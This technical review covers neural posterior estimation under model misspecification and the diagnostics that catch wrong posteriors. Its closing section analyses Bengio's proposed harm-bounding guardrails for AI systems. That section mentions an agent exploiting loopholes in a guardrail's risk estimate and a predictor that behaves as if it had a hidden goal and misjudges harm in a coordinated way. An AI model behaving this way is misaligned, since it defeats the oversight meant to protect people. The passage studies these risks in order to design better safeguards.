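Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, tested self-consistency with both exact and learned likelihoods. In one experiment, each dataset contained 100 observations from a 20-dimensional Gaussian whose mean had a prior centred on 0. They applied the self-consistency loss to 32 unlabeled datasets centred on 5, then used the network to estimate the evidence for new data. With the exact likelihood, the estimates were nearly perfect for data centred on 5 and had only a small error for data centred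 on 8. With a learned likelihood, self-consistency didn't consistently help, though it sometimes did when the likelihood network had been trained on a wider range of priors.

Even with the exact likelihood, self-consistency training helped less on data that were further from the unlabeled data used in training. In a second experiment, Kucharský and colleagues compared two models, using data shifted by 3 for self-consistency training. When the data were shifted by 6, the training still improved the estimates but left some bias.

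The self-consistency loss also doesn't correct misspecification, because it is lowest at the exact posterior of the assumed model. In the weighing example, a perfectly self-consistent network would return 4.95.

### Changing the model or the rule

To get closer to 0.5, the laboratory has to aim for something other than the original posterior. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) lists three approaches: summaries that leave out the misleading parts of the data, changes to Bayes' rule, and explicit models of the error.

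The simplest error model is one that the analyst guesses in advance. If the laboratory adds occasional typing errors to the simulator and retrains the network, the training data will include readings like 50, and the exact posterior under the revised simulator will largely ignore them. This addresses both failures only if the real fault resembles the simulated one. Kühmichel and colleagues say that such training makes the network somewhat less accurate on clean data but much more resistant to outliers.

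Modifying Bayes' rule doesn't require a guess about how the real data differ from the simulations. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power β below 1, so that the data count for less. With β = 0.1, the ten weighings count as one, and the posterior has a mean of 2.7 and an interval from 1.3 to 4.1. This posterior is less confident and closer to the true value of 0.5, but its interval still excludes it. In *Amortized Simulation-Based Inference in Generalized Bayes via Neural Posterior Estimation*, Sun, Nicholls and Lee (2026) trained one network that takes β as an input and returns the tempered posterior in a single pass. On four standard problems, its accuracy was competitive with that of MCMC-based samplers. The user still has to choose β, and Jewson notes that a single value can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter.

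Robust variational neural posterior estimation (RVNP) learns an error model from unlabeled real data. O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025), in *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, describe three stages:

1. Train a likelihood network and a posterior network on simulations.
2. Assume that real data are simulated data plus Gaussian noise. Fit the size and correlations of this noise together with the posterior network, so that the combined model gives the real observations a high probability.
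3. Fix the learned noise, add it to new simulated data, and train the posterior network further on the result.

The tests of RVNP used 100,000 simulations and 10,000 unlabeled observations for each of four problems. In the first, a model of tumour cells, the real data lacked cells from the tumour's core. In the second, an epidemic model, 5 percent of weekend infections appeared in Monday's count. In the third, a pendulum's measurement noise was 20 percent instead of 5 percent. In the fourth, the spectra came from stars whose properties differed from those most probable under the prior, so only the prior was wrong.

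The table shows the average difference between actual and stated coverage on 1,000 new observations. Negative scores mean overconfidence. Regions that never contained the true value would score about −0.5.

| Problem | Ordinary network | Self-consistency | Domain adaptation | Fixed error model | RVNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | −0.44 | −0.45 | −0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Epidemic | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.48 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
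| Pendulum | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.39 | −0.21 | 0.19 |
| Stellar spectra | −0.29 | −0.49 | −0.24 | −0.49 | 0.01 |

In the epidemic example, the ordinary network's credible regions hardly ever contained the true parameters, even though the reporting delay affected only 5 percent of weekend cases.

RVNP was the only method that avoided overconfidence on all four problems, although its posteriors for the pendulum were clearly too wide. The version in the table lets the noise vary with the parameters. A version with constant noise gave similar results.

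The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-consistency because O'Callaghan and colleagues measured coverage of the true parameters, while self-consistency training is meant to approximate the exact posterior under the wrong simulator. They also had to use a learned likelihood, which probably explains why the self-consistent network's parameter errors on the stellar spectra were almost four times the ordinary network's, even though the simulator was correct.

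RVNP gave poor coverage with very few real observations and became stable only above about 100. It is also slightly underconfident when the simulator is already correct. It needs a likelihood that a network can learn easily, and the real fault must resemble the assumed noise. Both versions add noise centred on zero, so neither can represent a balance that always reads 1 gram too high. O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest that other error models could include such an offset.

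### When two explanations fit the same data

Domain adaptation is meant to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real data without requiring a description of what the simulator gets wrong. During training, a penalty pushes the summaries of unlabeled real data towards the distribution of the simulated summaries. If the only difference is noise that the simulator lacks, the network can learn to ignore it.

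The penalty can also remove real information. Suppose 10,000 real objects weigh an average of 1 gram more than their labels, according to the balance. Domain adaptation would tend to shift their summaries back to the simulated average of 0. This is correct if the balance reads too high but wrong if the objects really are heavier, and the readings are identical in both cases.

Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues systematically evaluated domain adaptation in 2025. According to O'Callaghan and colleagues, the study found that domain adaptation can change what the parameters mean in return for better predictions of the data. The results on stellar spectra are consistent with this concern. The stars themselves differed from those the prior favours, and domain adaptation increased the average parameter error from 1.58 to 2.63.

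The ambiguity affects every method that uses only unlabeled data, including RVNP, so the analyst has to assume something about the fault. Weighing a few objects of known weight would resolve the ambiguity. Some methods use a small calibration set with known parameters, but O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that scientists often don't have one.

### Would exact Bayesian inference be any safer?

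Eliminating extrapolation error would not guarantee accurate answers on unfamiliar data, because even exact inference then depends on the prior. Suppose that every poisonous mushroom in a training set is both red and spotted, and every edible one is neither. The rules "red mushrooms are poisonous" and "spotted mushrooms are poisonous" fit equally well. If these are the only two candidates, the exact probability that a red mushroom without spots is poisonous equals the prior weight of the colour rule. With equal weights, the forecast is a sensible 50 percent. If the prior gave the colour rule only 1 percent, the forecast would be 1 percent, and a million more mushrooms of the same two kinds wouldn't change it.

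Experiments with Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of a network's weights, support the objection. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found in *Attacking Bayes* that small targeted changes to the inputs easily mislead these networks, even those trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC. They also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier studies that had claimed such networks were inherently robust. Approximating the posterior carefully doesn't protect a network if the prior over its weights favours rules that fail on unusual inputs.

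One reply is that the exact posterior can be justified even when the model is wrong. Jewson explains that it is the distribution that minimizes the sum of its average negative log likelihood and its KL divergence from the prior. Anyone who accepts this as the right balance between fitting the data and staying close to the prior can also accept the posterior.

In the weighing example, moving the estimate from 0.5 to 4.95 reduces the penalty for the mistyped reading by 211 nats, while the penalties for the other nine readings and the prior together rise by only 101 nats. The wrong estimate therefore scores better under this criterion. The laboratory would do better with a different criterion, such as a likelihood with heavier tails, which penalizes outliers less.

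Exact inference makes errors easier to trace. If the forecast for the red mushroom looks wrong, the analyst knows the cause must be the prior, the likelihood or the data. The analyst can then change the weight of the colour rule and recalculate to see how much the answer depends on it. The exact posterior also keeps both rules in proportion to their prior weights, whereas a single trained network may follow only one and give a confident answer.

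When real data differ from the training simulations, a surprising answer from amortized inference may come from the prior or from extrapolation error. Retraining with a different prior can change both at once, so it may not reveal which was responsible. An analyst who can't separate the two causes will find it harder to correct a false answer, although exact inference could also give a false answer.

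## Which checks catch a wrong posterior, and which miss it?

Researchers can study a network's error on its own with simulated data, because the prior and the simulator are correct by construction. Thiele (2026), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, describes the idea behind most of these checks. Researchers mix the true parameter that produced a simulated dataset with draws from the network's posterior for that dataset. If the posterior is exact, the true value is one more draw from the same distribution, and no strategy can pick it out more often than chance. Each check uses only one or a few strategies, so a network can pass with a wrong posterior that another strategy would have exposed.

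### Simulation-based calibration

The simplest strategy is to sort the values by size. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, turned it into a procedure now known as SBC. For the coin, it works as follows:

1. Draw a bias from the prior and simulate ten tosses.
2. Draw nine biases from the network's posterior for those tosses.
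3. Count how many of the nine are below the true bias. This count is the rank, a number from 0 to 9.
4. Repeat this for several hundred coins and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the posteriors are exact, all ten ranks are equally likely and the histogram is flat apart from chance variation. If the histogram isn't flat, its shape suggests what is wrong. With the overconfident network that returns Beta(80,40) instead of Beta(8,4), the true bias lies above or below all nine draws in nearly two thirds of cases instead of one fifth, so the histogram is U-shaped. Posteriors that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and posteriors centred too low produce too many high ranks. A model with several parameters needs a histogram for each.

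Talts and colleagues suggest about 20 simulations per bar, or 200 for the coin. With that many, chance alone can put a bar anywhere between roughly 10 and 31, so only large errors stand out. More simulations reveal smaller errors, and Kühmichel and colleagues note that running the test takes almost no computation with a trained network.

The network that always returns the prior passes both SBC and a test of expected coverage, because its draws and the true bias come from the same distribution. Several papers concluded that SBC could never detect this failure.

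### Ranking by something that uses the data

Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* that this conclusion was wrong. The blind spot comes from ranking the parameter alone. SBC works equally well with any number calculated from the parameter and the data together, and they mainly recommend using the likelihood.

Suppose a simulated coin shows 7 heads, and the network returns the prior. The analyst computes r⁷(1 − r)³ for the true bias and for each of the nine draws, then ranks the results. The true bias has a higher likelihood than about 79 percent of draws from the prior, because it helped produce the 7 heads and the draws did not. With an exact posterior, this figure would be 50 percent. The ranks pile up at the high end, which reveals the failure.

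Modrák and colleagues tested this on a model with two correlated parameters and three data points. When the posterior equalled the prior, each parameter passed the check, but the likelihood showed large discrepancies after a handful of simulations. Exposing a posterior that ignored one of the three data points took about 20 simulations. When the posterior gave each parameter the right distribution but omitted the correlation, the individual parameters again passed. Their sum, difference and product failed, and the likelihood was the first quantity to show a serious problem.

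The joint likelihood is less sensitive when the error is small. When one of 20 data points was ignored, the discrepancy in the joint likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations. Testing the likelihood of the ignored point alone revealed the error much sooner, but an analyst would have to know which point to test or test them all.

In theory, the ratio of the exact posterior density to the network's density always exposes a wrong posterior, as Modrák and colleagues prove, but computing it requires the exact posterior. They also constructed a wrong posterior that passed when each parameter was checked separately, because its errors on datasets with a positive average cancelled its errors on the others. They struggled to think of an error of this kind that could plausibly arise by accident, though their experience is mostly with bugs in code and with samplers rather than with neural networks.

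Many simulators have no computable likelihood. An analyst can then rank a simpler quantity, such as the distance between the coin's bias and the observed fraction of heads. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the average distance from 0.7 is 0.11 for true biases and 0.29 for draws from the prior.

### Random reference points

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) presents TARP, short for "tests of accuracy with random points", which is designed for posteriors with many parameters. For each simulated dataset, the analyst picks a reference point in the parameter space and finds the share of posterior draws that are closer to it than the true parameter is. Over many simulations, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. TARP needs only draws from the network, whereas the usual coverage test for several parameters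 at once also needs the network's density, which some generative models can't readily provide.

In one experiment, Lemos and colleagues inferred a 256-pixel image of a galaxy whose light was distorted by another galaxy's gravity. With 500 simulations, TARP distinguished an exact sampler from a subtly biased one. It also detected a bias they had designed to pass the usual coverage test.

*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, which introduced TARP, proves that a posterior is exact if the coverage is right for every way of choosing the reference point as a function of the data. This condition can't be fully checked in practice, since nobody can try every function. It is also easy to overlook that the reference points need to depend on the data. If they don't, a network that returns the prior also passes TARP. In a test with a single unknown and 50 measurements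 of it, this network passed when the reference points were drawn at random from a fixed range. It failed when each reference point was the first measurement plus a random number between 0 and 1.

### A cosmology network that passed

*Coverage is not enough* (Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier, 2026) examined networks that had passed both SBC and TARP. The networks infer f_NL, which measures how far the density fluctuations of the early universe departed from a Gaussian pattern. Alokda and colleagues trained them by ratio estimation on 800 simulated universes with f_NL between −300 and 300. The data were one or more of three summaries of how matter clumps: the power spectrum (which describes pairs of points), the bispectrum (triples), and a set of wavelet coefficients.

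The SBC histograms were consistent with being flat, and the networks passed between 95 and 98 percent of 1,000 TARP runs. Alokda and colleagues then applied the networks to 1,000 simulated universes that all had f_NL = 0. The networks' 68 percent intervals contained zero in only 58 to 62 percent of these universes, depending on the summaries, compared with 70 to 73 percent for the intervals from an ordinary likelihood-based analysis.

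Even exact posteriors can have the wrong coverage at a single true value. For a coin that never lands heads, the exact central 95 percent interval after ten tosses runs from 0.002 to 0.285, so it never contains the true bias of 0. Alokda and colleagues therefore use these figures only to compare the two methods. However, they note that stated and actual coverage should agree when posteriors are approximately Gaussian, which was roughly the case here, so the shortfall probably reflects a real error.

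The networks failed most clearly when combining data. Adding the bispectrum to the power spectrum should usually narrow the posterior. In the likelihood-based analysis, the combined posterior was at least as narrow as the narrower of the two separate posteriors in 84.3 percent of the universes. With the networks, this happened in 6.7 percent. Input size doesn't explain the failure, because adding the wavelet coefficients too made the input larger but raised the figure to 48 percent.

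Several things help to explain why the checks missed these problems:

- SBC and TARP average over all values of f_NL from −300 to 300, so errors near zero can cancel against errors elsewhere.
- Both checks used 200 simulations. The margin of error on 68 percent coverage is then about 6.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the shortfall.
- Alokda and colleagues chose the training settings from 300 trials by how flat the SBC histogram was. Thiele recommends keeping some diagnostics out of this choice, since a network can overfit to a check as it can to data. This is only part of the explanation, because networks chosen by their ordinary loss also passed, and their combined posterior was the narrowest in only 19.8 percent of cases.
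- The TARP reference points came from the prior, so they did not depend on the data.

The last point probably matters most for the combined data. Modrák and colleagues prove that a network can ignore part of the data, return the exact posterior given the rest, and still pass SBC on every quantity that doesn't involve the ignored part. Similarly, a network that makes poor use of the power spectrum and the bispectrum together can return a posterior that is too wide for the data it received but still has the right coverage on average. Reference points that depended on the data might have exposed this.

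The likelihood-based analysis is an imperfect reference because it assumes that the summaries are Gaussian. Only the power spectrum passed all six tests of this assumption. But the low coverage also appeared with the power spectrum alone, where the reference is most trustworthy. Alokda and colleagues also trained two other types of network on the power spectrum. All three types passed SBC and TARP, yet their posterior widths for the same universe typically differed by up to 10 to 25 percent.

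### A test for one observation

The local classifier two-sample test, or L-C2ST, checks the posterior for a single observation without any draws from the exact posterior. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, train a classifier on simulated datasets, each paired with a parameter. In half of the pairs the parameter is the true one, and in the other half it is a draw from the network's posterior for that dataset. For the best possible classifier, the output at a given parameter value is

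exact density ÷ (exact density + network's density)

If the network is exact for a dataset, the perfect classifier outputs one half at every parameter value. To test the real observation, the analyst draws parameters from the network's posterior for it, runs them through the classifier, and averages the squared difference between the output and one half. For a network that returns the prior after 7 heads, the perfect classifier outputs 0.75 at a bias of 0.7 and 0.09 at a bias of 0.3, and the average squared difference is about 0.11, compared with 0 for the exact posterior.

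A real classifier never outputs exactly one half, so the analyst also trains classifiers on data with shuffled labels to see how large the score gets by chance. The original classifier's outputs also show where the network's posterior has too much or too little probability, and therefore whether it is too wide, too narrow or off-centre.

Linhart and colleagues tested L-C2ST on a four-parameter model of brain signals. They trained the posterior network on 50,000 simulations and used 10,000 more for the checks. SBC, applied to each parameter separately, detected no error. A coverage test on all four parameters together revealed an error but not where it was. L-C2ST, applied to nine observations, showed that the error grew as the gain parameter moved from zero towards the edges of its prior range.

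The guarantee behind L-C2ST holds only for a perfect classifier and unlimited draws. A classifier that has learned too little outputs values near one half everywhere, which makes the posterior appear to pass. This may have happened on SLCP, the artificial benchmark problem on which several networks were overconfident. As training simulations were added, the L-C2ST score fell much faster than the score of a comparison test that used draws from the exact posterior, yet the comparison test still rejected the network's posteriors at least 90 percent of the time.

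Linhart and colleagues acknowledge that a good classifier isn't obviously easier to train than a good posterior network, but they suggest that using two different kinds of machine learning makes a shared failure less likely. Thiele adds that local tests may need more simulations than researchers can feasibly run. Software is no longer an obstacle, since the *GenSBI* library (Amerio, 2026) includes SBC, TARP and L-C2ST.

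The posterior predictive check is an older check for one observation, and it needs no second network. The analyst draws parameters from the network's posterior for the real data, runs the simulator with them, and compares the results with the real data. This can expose a wrong simulator or a bad network, but it doesn't show which one caused the mismatch. A wrong posterior can also easily pass. The overconfident Beta(80,40), for example, predicts an average of about 6.7 heads in ten tosses, so the observed 7 looks typical.

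### Why no test can certify every input

Local tests like L-C2ST rely on assumptions about the classifier, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Lei and Wasserman proved in 2014 that, when inputs vary continuously, no useful method can guarantee coverage at practically every input value from a finite sample without assumptions about the distribution. A method with that guarantee would have to return regions of infinite average size if the unknown is unbounded.

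A continuous input never occurs exactly twice, and test simulations can miss a whole region of inputs. Suppose a network is badly wrong on a small region that accounts for 1 in 100,000 simulations. With 10,000 test simulations, there is about a 90 percent chance that none falls in that region. The test results would then look the same as those of a network without the fault.

Barber, Candès and colleagues found that weakening the guarantee to apply only to groups of inputs above a certain size doesn't help much. To guarantee 90 percent coverage in every group that makes up at least 1 percent of the data, a method can do little better than return regions with 99.9 percent coverage overall.

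An analyst can get around these theorems in some ways. The coin example has only 11 possible head counts, so an analyst can simulate a million coins and check each count separately on about 90,000 of them. With continuous data, an analyst can assume that the network's error changes smoothly with the input, which makes nearby simulations informative. The strongest option is to use extra information about the observation itself, which a computable likelihood provides.

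### Importance sampling as a check and a repair

If the likelihood is available, the analyst can weight each draw from the network's posterior by

weight = prior × likelihood ÷ network's density

Draws from places where the network's posterior has too little probability get large weights, and draws from places where it has too much get small ones. The weighted draws approximate the exact posterior, and the average weight estimates the evidence. If the network is exact, all the weights are equal, so their spread measures the network's error on this particular dataset. A common summary is the effective sample size:

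effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

It equals the number of draws if all the weights are equal, and it is close to 1 if one weight dominates.

Weighting the draws easily corrects the network that returns the prior. After 7 heads in 10 flips, 1,000 weighted draws from the uniform prior have an effective sample size of about 470, enough to describe the Beta(8,4) posterior well even though the network learned nothing. In problems with many parameters, almost all draws from the prior would miss the posterior, and weighting would fail.

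The overconfident Beta(80,40) is much harder to repair. Its draws rarely fall outside 0.58 to 0.75, and the few that do have enormous weights. The effective sample size can look acceptable until one of these draws appears. Vehtari and colleagues developed the Pareto diagnostic to give an earlier warning. It fits a curve to the largest weights and estimates k, which measures how heavy their tail is. If k is above 0.5, the variance of the weights is infinite, and if it is above 1, their mean is infinite too. The usual advice is to trust the weighted draws only if k is below about 0.7.

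For Beta(80,40), the weights grow like r⁻⁷² as the bias r approaches 0, while the probability of a draw below r shrinks like r⁸⁰, so the true value of k is 72/80, or 0.9. By a rule of thumb from the same work, reliable estimates need about 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws, which is roughly 2,000 for k = 0.7 and ten billion for k = 0.9. Importance sampling is therefore much better at correcting posteriors that are too wide than ones that are too narrow.

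Neither diagnostic can detect a part of the posterior that contains no draws. Suppose the posterior for the thrown ball has two equal peaks and the network reproduces only one of them, perfectly. All the weights are then equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, even though half of the posterior is missing. If the network instead gives the second peak a probability of 0.1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that none of 1,000 draws lands on it and both diagnostics miss the error. If exactly one draw lands there, its weight is about a thousand times that of the others, and the effective sample size drops to 4. With 10,000 draws, the chance of missing the peak is less than 1 in 20,000. Training on forward KL makes such omissions less likely.

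### Weighing colliding black holes

Gravitational-wave astronomy suits this method well. When two black holes merge, detectors record a faint signal in noise, and astronomers use it to infer about 15 parameters, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky. They can compute the likelihood from models of the signal and the noise, but a conventional sampler has to compute it a very large number of times.

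In 2023, Dax and colleagues applied importance sampling to the posteriors of a network trained on simulated mergers. They analysed 42 real mergers recorded by the LIGO and Virgo detectors, using two models of the signal. The median sample efficiency, which is the effective sample size divided by the number of draws, was about 10 percent. At that efficiency, 100,000 draws are equivalent to 10,000 independent draws from the exact posterior, and the statistical uncertainty in the logarithm of the evidence is about 0.01. They put the efficiency at about a hundred times that of standard samplers. The uncertainty in the log evidence also fell about tenfold.

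The median efficiency was 10 percent, so half of the analyses had a lower one. A very low efficiency identifies events for which the network's answer is unreliable, and an astronomer can then generate more draws or run a conventional sampler. This check gives stronger evidence for these posteriors than a good average on simulations, because it is done on the actual events. It still depends on the draws reaching every part of the posterior, and it corrects the network only towards the posterior under the assumed signal and noise.

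### Accept, correct or hand over

Checking each dataset in this way allows an analyst to spend computation only where the network needs help. In 2024, Li, Vehtari and colleagues proposed an amortized Bayesian workflow for analysing large numbers of datasets with a known likelihood. After training and average calibration checks, each dataset goes through up to three steps:

1. The network generates posterior draws. If an outlier test finds that the dataset resembles the training simulations, the analyst accepts the draws.
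2. Otherwise, the analyst computes importance weights. If the Pareto diagnostic is below 0.7, the analyst accepts the weighted draws.
3. Otherwise, the analyst runs MCMC, starting many short chains from the draws of the earlier steps so that they need less time to converge.

The workflow keeps most of the speed of amortized inference when most datasets pass the first step. That step is also its weakest point, because a network can be wrong on familiar data, as prior-fitted networks were near decision boundaries. An analyst with enough compute for the likelihoods could catch such errors by calculating weights for every dataset. A missing peak is harder to catch because it can go undetected in the second step, and even the MCMC chains may not find it if they all start from the network's draws.

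When the likelihood is unavailable, the second and third steps are impossible. A learned likelihood can replace it, but it may be as unreliable as the posterior network, as in self-consistency training.

### The checks compared

The table lists the main checks. Those that rely only on simulated data can't reveal that the simulator itself is wrong.

| Check | What it needs | Average or local? | Errors that can escape |
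|---|---|---|---|
| SBC on the parameters alone | Several hundred new simulations | Average | Ignored data, wrong correlations, errors that cancel between datasets |
| SBC with data-dependent quantities | New simulations, and the likelihood or another suitable quantity | Average | Errors that barely affect the chosen quantities, such as one ignored point among many |
| TARP | New simulations, posterior draws and a measure of distance | Average | Ignored data, if the reference points don't depend on the data; rare failures |
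| Coverage at one true value | Many simulations at that value, and a reference method or near-Gaussian posteriors | Local in the parameter, average over datasets | Errors at other values or on particular datasets |
| L-C2ST | Often thousands of simulations and a well-trained classifier | Local | Errors the classifier hasn't learned to recognize; errors on data unlike the simulations |
| Posterior predictive check | New simulations from the posterior for the real data | Local | A posterior of the wrong width whose simulations still resemble the data |
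| Importance sampling | A likelihood and a network density that can be computed | Local | Peaks that contain no draws; a wrong model |
| Comparison with long MCMC runs | A computable likelihood and much more time | Local | Peaks that the chains also miss; a wrong model |
| Disagreement between networks | Several separately trained networks | Local | Errors that all the networks share |
| Outlier detection | Summaries of the real data and of simulations | Local | Bad answers on familiar data; a wrong model whose data look ordinary |

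## What do safety arguments built on approximate posteriors assume?

Some researchers want to use approximate posteriors in a guardrail for AI systems. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action or answer will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. A mistake here might be irreversible, whereas an astronomer with a doubtful posterior can usually repeat the analysis. Yoshua Bengio and various collaborators have developed the guardrail idea in several papers, which differ in how accurate the posterior has to be.

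### The most pessimistic plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start from an exact posterior over theories of how the world works. Each theory gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. Averaging these probabilities, weighted by the posterior, gives the usual Bayesian prediction, but this average will be much too low if the true theory predicts harm and currently has little weight. Their guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives.

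To decide which theories are plausible, the guardrail ranks them by posterior weight and keeps a theory if

weight of the theory ≥ α × (its own weight + the weights of all likelier theories)

where α is a cut-off between 0 and 1. Suppose there are three theories and α is 0.05:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Weight needed to stay | Kept? | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.045 | Yes | 0.001 |
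| B | 0.08 | 0.049 | Yes | 0.05 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.050 | No | 0.6 |

The guardrail reports 0.05, the figure from theory B. The average over all three theories is only 0.017.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure is no lower than the true theory's probability of harm, provided that

α < δ × prior weight of the true theory

If the true theory has a prior weight of 0.5 and α is 0.05, δ must be slightly more than 0.1, so the guarantee holds with a probability of almost 90 percent. Otherwise, the true theory may be one that the cut-off has removed, like C. If the true theory's prior weight is 0.05 or less, this cut-off gives no guarantee.

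The proof tracks the true theory's weight as data arrive. Unlucky data can lower the weight, but its reciprocal does not rise on average, so the chance that the weight ever drops below δ times its prior value is at most δ. The theory stays on the list as long as its weight is at least α, because the weights sum to at most 1. The bound then holds for every action at every time, which is much stronger than a guarantee of low average error.

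A version for independent observations has no cut-off. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, which in the example is C, so the bound is 0.6. This bound becomes valid once there is enough data, but the theorem doesn't specify how much.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated game where a player repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards. A reward above a fixed limit counts as an explosion and ends the game, which otherwise lasts 25 turns. The game has only 1,024 candidate theories, so they could compute the posterior exactly. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the player caused few explosions but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, its results were similar to those of a guardrail that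 used the average, sometimes safer and sometimes not.

Even a guardrail based on the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10 percent per action. If every action carries a 10 percent risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns is 93 percent.

### A small error in the weights

Now suppose a network approximates the posterior and gives the three theories weights of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. Theory B falls below the 0.049 it needs, so only A remains, and the guardrail outputs a harm probability of 0.001 instead of 0.05. Yet the KL divergence from the exact weights to the network's is only 0.03 nats, and the average probability of harm falls slightly, from 1.7 to 1.4 percent. With a threshold of 1 percent, a guardrail based on the average would still block the action, but the one meant to be more cautious would allow it.

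An error of the same size can also make the guardrail too strict. If the 0.05 that B loses goes to C, C moves into second place with 0.07 and the guardrail reports 0.6. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01 would keep all three theories under any of these sets of weights, but the guardrail would then always report 0.6, even with the exact weights.

Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems and ask how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate. They also note that approximating the list of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior. When there are too many theories to list, a network has to search for them, and a dangerous theory that it never finds cannot raise the bound.

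### Does more computation bring the posterior closer?

In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio expects more computing power to reduce the error in the approximate posterior. Trained estimators can converge to the exact posterior as computation grows without limit, even with finite data.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) builds on this idea in its plan for Scientist AI, a system with two parts. A world model would generate causal theories with probabilities close to their posterior weights. An inference machine, a second network trained largely on data simulated from those theories, would then estimate the probability of any statement in a given context. It should average over theories that explain the data equally well, as the exact forecast did with the two rules about mushrooms.

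According to the plan's overview, Scientist AI becomes safer and more accurate with more computing power. A later passage calls the improvement reliable, and the technical section says a larger network will always perform better. The argument is that the training loss has a single minimum at the exact posterior, as in a GFlowNet with zero loss, and that researchers can simulate as much training data as their resources allow.

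These facts establish what successful training would produce, but not that each increase in computation brings training closer to that result. Separately trained prior-fitted networks, for example, still disagreed after training on much more simulated data. According to the plan itself, researchers have so far used these methods only on short theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than the leading AI systems. The evidence supports a guarantee in the limit, which is weaker than the word "reliably" implies.

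The plan is more careful when it discusses finite resources. It compares searching for good theories to finding every mountain in the world with just an altimeter, and concedes that only visiting every point would guarantee success. As a remedy, it proposes giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, but this doesn't help with a danger that no scientist has thought of.

For smaller errors, the plan proposes confidence intervals around each predicted probability. If the estimated risk is 0.8 percent with an interval from 0.3 to 2 percent, a guardrail with a 1 percent threshold should block the action. The plan calls this kind of doubt "computational uncertainty", because more computation would reduce it. For adversarial or unfamiliar queries, it proposes extra reasoning at query time.

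A less obvious problem is that the scores used in training may themselves be approximate. A theory usually leaves many details open, so calculating how well it explains the data requires averaging over them, and the plan is to use the inference machine for this. Theories that need a lot of computation will then tend to get likelihoods that are too low. The plan presents this as partly an advantage, since it would favour chemistry over quantum physics for large molecules. But a detailed theory of a rare accident could lose weight in the same way, as B did when its weight fell from 0.08 to 0.03. The training loss could reach zero even if the theories' weights were wrong, because it measures the network's error against the approximate scores.

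### The 2026 argument assumes convergence

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns the plan into a more formal argument. The predictor's training data records most text as something somebody said, such as "author A wrote X", and direct measurements and proofs as facts. Whether X is true is then a hidden variable, and the predictor should return the posterior probability that X is true, given a fixed dataset.

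They place two main requirements on training:

- The loss must be zero for the exact posterior and positive for every other predictor.
- Training must not reward, penalize or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers.

The first requirement ensures only that the training objective has its minimum at the true posterior. Convergence to that minimum comes from Assumption 4.13, which states that as training continues, the share of real queries on which the predictor is off by more than some margin falls to zero, and so does the margin. The paper does not prove this or give a rate.

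A result on caution follows almost immediately from Assumption 4.13 and adds little to it. The result covers cases where the predictor is nearly certain but the exact posterior is not. At a level of 2 percent, for example, the predictor fails if it puts a risk below 1 percent when the exact posterior puts it above 2 percent. Each such failure is an error of more than one percentage point, and the assumption already makes errors of that size vanishingly rare, so the share of queries with such failures falls to zero.

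The level also has to suit the risk. If the exact probability of harm is 1 percent and the predictor reports 0.01 percent, this counts as a failure only at levels below 1 percent. It doesn't count at the 2 percent level because the exact risk isn't above 2 percent. The result covers every level with enough training, but nobody knows how much any particular level needs.

Bengio and colleagues say that a predictor with finite training may be overconfident on rare queries. They compare this to established scientific theories that fail under conditions nobody had tested. They suggest wider confidence intervals where safety is at stake, although the queries that cause overconfidence become rarer with training.

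Their claim about interval decisions shows how a guardrail could allow for known errors. If the predictor is within 0.3 percentage points of the exact posterior on 99.9 percent of queries, a guardrail with a threshold of 1 percent should accept only estimates below 0.7 percent. It will then wrongly accept at most 0.1 percent of all queries. However, the predictor's larger errors can be concentrated on dangerous queries. If 10,000 of a million queries are really above the threshold, the guardrail could let through 1,000 of them, or a tenth.

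Someone also has to measure the error before choosing the margin, and the paper leaves this to future work. It points out that a user could ask the predictor about the statement "the exact posterior probability is below 1 percent", which is itself either true or false, but the answer would come from the same imperfect network.

The arguments also require safety queries to have a minimum share of the training weight. If that share is 1 percent, the average loss on safety queries can still be up to 100 times the overall average.

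### A bound on dangerous predictors

The paper's second argument concerns the possibility that training accidentally produces a predictor that behaves as if it had a hidden goal and misjudges harm in a coordinated way. The argument doesn't depend on the predictor being close to the posterior.

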